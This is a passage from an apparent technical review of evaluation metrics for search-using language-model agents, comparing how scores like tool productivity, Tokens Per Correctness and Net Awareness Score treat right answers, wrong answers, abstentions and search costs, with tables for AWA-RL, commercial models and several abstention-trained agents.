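| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 0.561 | 0.633 | 44.2 | 37.9 | 29.9 | 14.0 |
| Fixed reward of 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 0.550 | 0.622 | 42.4 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 15.6 |

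Each agent is the best of the four over some range of the penalty λ. The agent with no reward for declining is best below about 0.15, the γ = 0.2 agent from there to about 0.59, the γ = 1 agent from there to about 1.1, and the fixed-reward agent above that. Above about 3.1, all four do worse than an agent that declines everything. A designer who wants answers only at 80% confidence, which means a penalty of 4, therefore shouldn't use any of them unchanged.

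The last change of lead is uncertain. On the 3,000 test questions, the γ = 1 agent gave about 60 more right answers and 54 more wrong ones than the fixed-reward agent, and two training runs with identical settings could easily differ by that much. The first two changes are based on larger differences in wrong answers (471 and 360).

The paper also reports six agents trained after a warm start with a fixed or variable reward for declining. With these included, γ = 0.2 is the best choice only when the penalty for a wrong answer is between about 0.31 and 0.59. Its RA-F1 implies a penalty of 0.41, which is within that range and explains why it ranked first. A different agent from the same experiments would be better for a designer whose users are harmed more by wrong answers than this range assumes.

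These scores don't include a penalty for searching, because the published results don't give the number of searches for each agent. Including one could easily change the ranking. At λ = 1, the γ = 1 agent leads the γ = 0.2 agent by 4.9 points per 100 questions. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, that lead would disappear if the γ = 1 agent averaged one more search per question than the γ = 0.2 agent.

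### Two scores that include searches

Wang and colleagues, who developed OTC, measured the benefit of searching with tool productivity, the number of right answers divided by the number of tool calls. The *SAAS* method raised its 7-billion-parameter agent's tool productivity from 0.17 to 0.50 by cutting searches by two-thirds with a small loss of accuracy.

Another search raises this ratio only if it adds more right answers than the agent's current average per search. That threshold is 0.17 of a right answer for the first agent and 0.50 for the second. The less an agent searches, the higher the threshold for its next search, even though the search engine charges the same. An agent that gets a single question right and never searches has infinite tool productivity. The formula doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, so it doesn't penalize an agent for inventing an answer.

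Limits on tool calls also affect tool productivity. On a set of contest mathematics problems, *AdaTIR* reports more than 3.6 times the tool productivity of OTC. But the AdaTIR model could make only one tool call per problem, while the OTC runs allowed three, according to a note on the results. The lower limit may have produced some of the gain.

Xie and colleagues proposed Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), which adds up the computing cost of all responses and divides it by the number of correct ones. A correct response is a right answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one. The cost of a response is

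tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

A lower TPC is better. A wrong answer only adds its tokens to the total, so it raises TPC by the same amount as a needless abstention of the same length.

Tokens per correct response (TPC) penalizes searching heavily. If a model's TPC is already below 500, a search can't improve it, even when the search turns a certain failure into a certain success. Giving GPT-4o-mini search raised its share of correct responses from 55.5% to about 59.7%, but it also raised its TPC from 176 to 828. Whether the extra correct responses justified the searches depends on how much a correct response is worth to the user, which TPC doesn't measure.

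The 500-token figure also seems to come from an arithmetic mistake. Xie and colleagues base it on prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million tokens written. At those prices, a search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens, nearly 17 times the charge in the formula.

TPC is more useful when the number of correct responses hardly changes. When OpenAI's o4-mini went from its low to its high reasoning setting, the share of correct responses fell from 60.4% to 60.0% while TPC rose from 517 to 1,492, so the higher setting was clearly wasteful on these questions. TPC alone can't show whether the waste came from searching or from longer reasoning.

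Average search counts can also hide which searches an agent skipped. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* measured how much accuracy models lost per tool call avoided when prompts discouraged tool use. For one 4-billion-parameter model, the loss per avoided call was about 2.5 times as large on hard tasks as on easy ones. Two agents that run the same number of searches may therefore have skipped searches that differ greatly in how much they would have improved accuracy.

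### AWA-RL in another group's test

A score from one test may not carry over to another. Yang and colleagues ran the released AWA-RL model with its own prompt and output format. It declined 0.0% of their deleted-evidence questions and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the questions in seven ordinary sets. The preferred agent in the AWA-RL paper had declined 19.2% of its test questions.

In an audit of 507 deleted-evidence questions, the model never abstained, but it gave a final answer to only 26.8% of them, and all of those answers were wrong. In 59.6% of cases it asked for a fifth search when the limit was four, and in the other 13.6% it ran past the length limit for a single turn. Reporting only the zero abstentions would wrongly suggest that the model invented an answer every time.

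Several differences between the tests could explain the missing abstentions:

- The AWA-RL agent had up to 20 turns in its own tests. It may have needed more than four searches before it would decline. Raising the limit to eight increased its accuracy on intact evidence from 24.3% to 30.4%, so the lower limit did hurt it, but abstention on deleted-evidence questions rose only to 0.5–0.6%.
- The agent received three passages per search instead of the five it had trained with. Giving it five, still with four searches, left abstention at 0.0%.
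- The program that detected abstentions looked for the word "ABSTAIN" and for phrases such as "I do not know" and "insufficient information". The AWA-RL prompt tells the model to write "not enough information", which is not among the examples listed. If the program missed that phrase, it would have counted some abstentions as wrong answers, though at most 26.8% of the audited cases.
- The released model may come from a run with a different γ from the preferred agent. The agent trained without a reward for declining abstained on only 1.2% of questions in the original tests.

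The missing evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the model also almost never declined on ordinary questions, including those from the three sets in its original tests. Running the released model on the same questions under both search limits, and having a person read the final outputs, would distinguish between most of these possibilities.

A prompt that allowed declining was enough to make Search-R1 abstain far more often on these questions. But the AWA-RL prompt already allowed declining, so a lack of permission can't explain AWA-RL's result.

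### Commercial models with and without search

In their October 2026 study of five commercial models, Pathirage and Srijomkwan recorded both whether each model searched and how it responded. The 400 multiple-choice questions covered recent news and familiar facts, and each included "not enough information" as an option.

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on most of the news questions and almost none of the familiar ones, while Mistral Small rarely searched and often declined to answer instead. Search worked well for Mistral Small when it used it, giving 38 right answers out of 39. Of the 152 news questions on which it didn't search, it declined 90, got 42 right and got 20 wrong.

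The study's main score for these questions, the Net Awareness Score, runs from −1 to 1. Mistral Small scored −0.51, partly because the metric counts declining without searching and answering wrongly without searching as the same failure. Counting them the same makes sense if searching has almost no downside, but it hides the difference between 90 harmless abstentions and 20 wrong answers.

Counting the outcomes separately avoids this. GPT-5 mini was right on 82.5% of news questions, wrong on 3.5%, and searched on 91.5%. Mistral Small was right on 41.9%, wrong on 11.0%, and searched on 20.4%. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and each question on which a model searched incurs a fixed search penalty, GPT-5 mini scores higher until that penalty reaches about 0.68 points.

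The counts also show why a guessing rate means little unless you know whether the model could search. One way to measure guessing is to take the questions a model didn't get right and find the share it answered anyway. The table gives this share for the news questions, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Search allowed? | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
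| GPT-5 mini | No | 73 | 28 | 99 | 22% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 165 | 7 | 28 | 20% |
| Grok 4 Fast | No | 47 | 13 | 140 | 8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Yes | 166 | 3 | 31 | 9% |
| Mistral Small | No | 78 | 35 | 86 | 29% |
| Mistral Small | Yes | 80 | 21 | 90 | 19% |

Search cut GPT-5 mini's wrong answers by three-quarters, but its guessing rate barely changed because its abstentions fell by almost the same proportion. Grok 4 Fast also gave far fewer wrong answers with search, though its guessing rate rose slightly. To know how often a model will mislead them, users also need the number of wrong answers.

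The comparison between models has several weaknesses. Four models received an instruction to search only for current or obscure information, but GPT-5 mini did not because of a programming error. The program recorded Gemini 2.5 Flash as searching on all 400 questions, whether or not it had, so its search behavior is unknown. Claude 3.5 Haiku had recorded searches on 64% of news questions but then declined to answer most of those. In 31 of the 79 it declined, its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, which suggests that its final answer did not use the search results.

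Some questions were also faulty. A few referred to "the article" without naming it, which may explain some of the roughly 12% of questions that the two best models declined after searching. Others were easy to guess from the options; without search, the five models were right on 69–79% of the news questions they attempted. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures don't describe the strongest systems of late 2026.

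### What a sound test reports

A test can avoid hidden prices by stating λ and c before comparing agents and calculating

score = share right − λ × share wrong − c × searches per question

An evaluation should also publish the counts behind its score, so that readers with other needs can assign their own values to the outcomes. These counts are the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, each split by whether the agent searched, and the total number of searches. Rollouts that ran out of searches or space belong in a separate column. In the AWA-RL audit, 73% of the questions would have been in that column.

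Evaluators also have to define what counts as an abstention. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, they had removed the source for Colin Kaepernick's preferred childhood nickname. Search-R1 searched for the nickname three times and then gave a hedged reply, which their program scored as a wrong answer. Xie and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty without committing to an answer, so their judge might have scored the same reply as correct. In Xie and colleagues' study, three language-model judges agreed with one another on 92.3% of abstention decisions, and their judge's decisions matched human annotations 84% of the time.

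Even exact counts can't show whether an agent declined for the right reason unless the test includes each question twice, once with the evidence present and once with it removed. The next table compares four agents on such pairs.

| Agent | Declined, evidence removed | Declined, evidence present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADAM-RAG | 84.4% | 76% | 8 points |
| EchoSpec, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% | 25.0% | 28 points |
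| EchoSpec, Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 27.8% | 10 points |
| Search-R1, with a prompt that allows declining | 36.6% | 30.2% | 6 points |

MADAM-RAG declined most often when the evidence was removed (first column), but it declined nearly as often when the evidence was there. The Llama agent was much better at distinguishing the two situations. Correct answers to the questions with evidence removed also need a separate count, since a model may be able to answer correctly without the missing passage.

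Finally, the ranking can depend on what share of the test questions lack evidence. At λ = 0.1, AutoRefine scored 39 on the ordinary question sets and EchoSpec's Qwen agent scored 31. When the evidence was missing, AutoRefine never declined and EchoSpec declined 37.6% of the time. If declining such a question earns 1 and answering it loses 0.1, EchoSpec overtakes AutoRefine once about one question in six lacks evidence. This estimate is rough because the two sets of results come from different questions, but any report of test results clearly has to include the share of questions that lack evidence.
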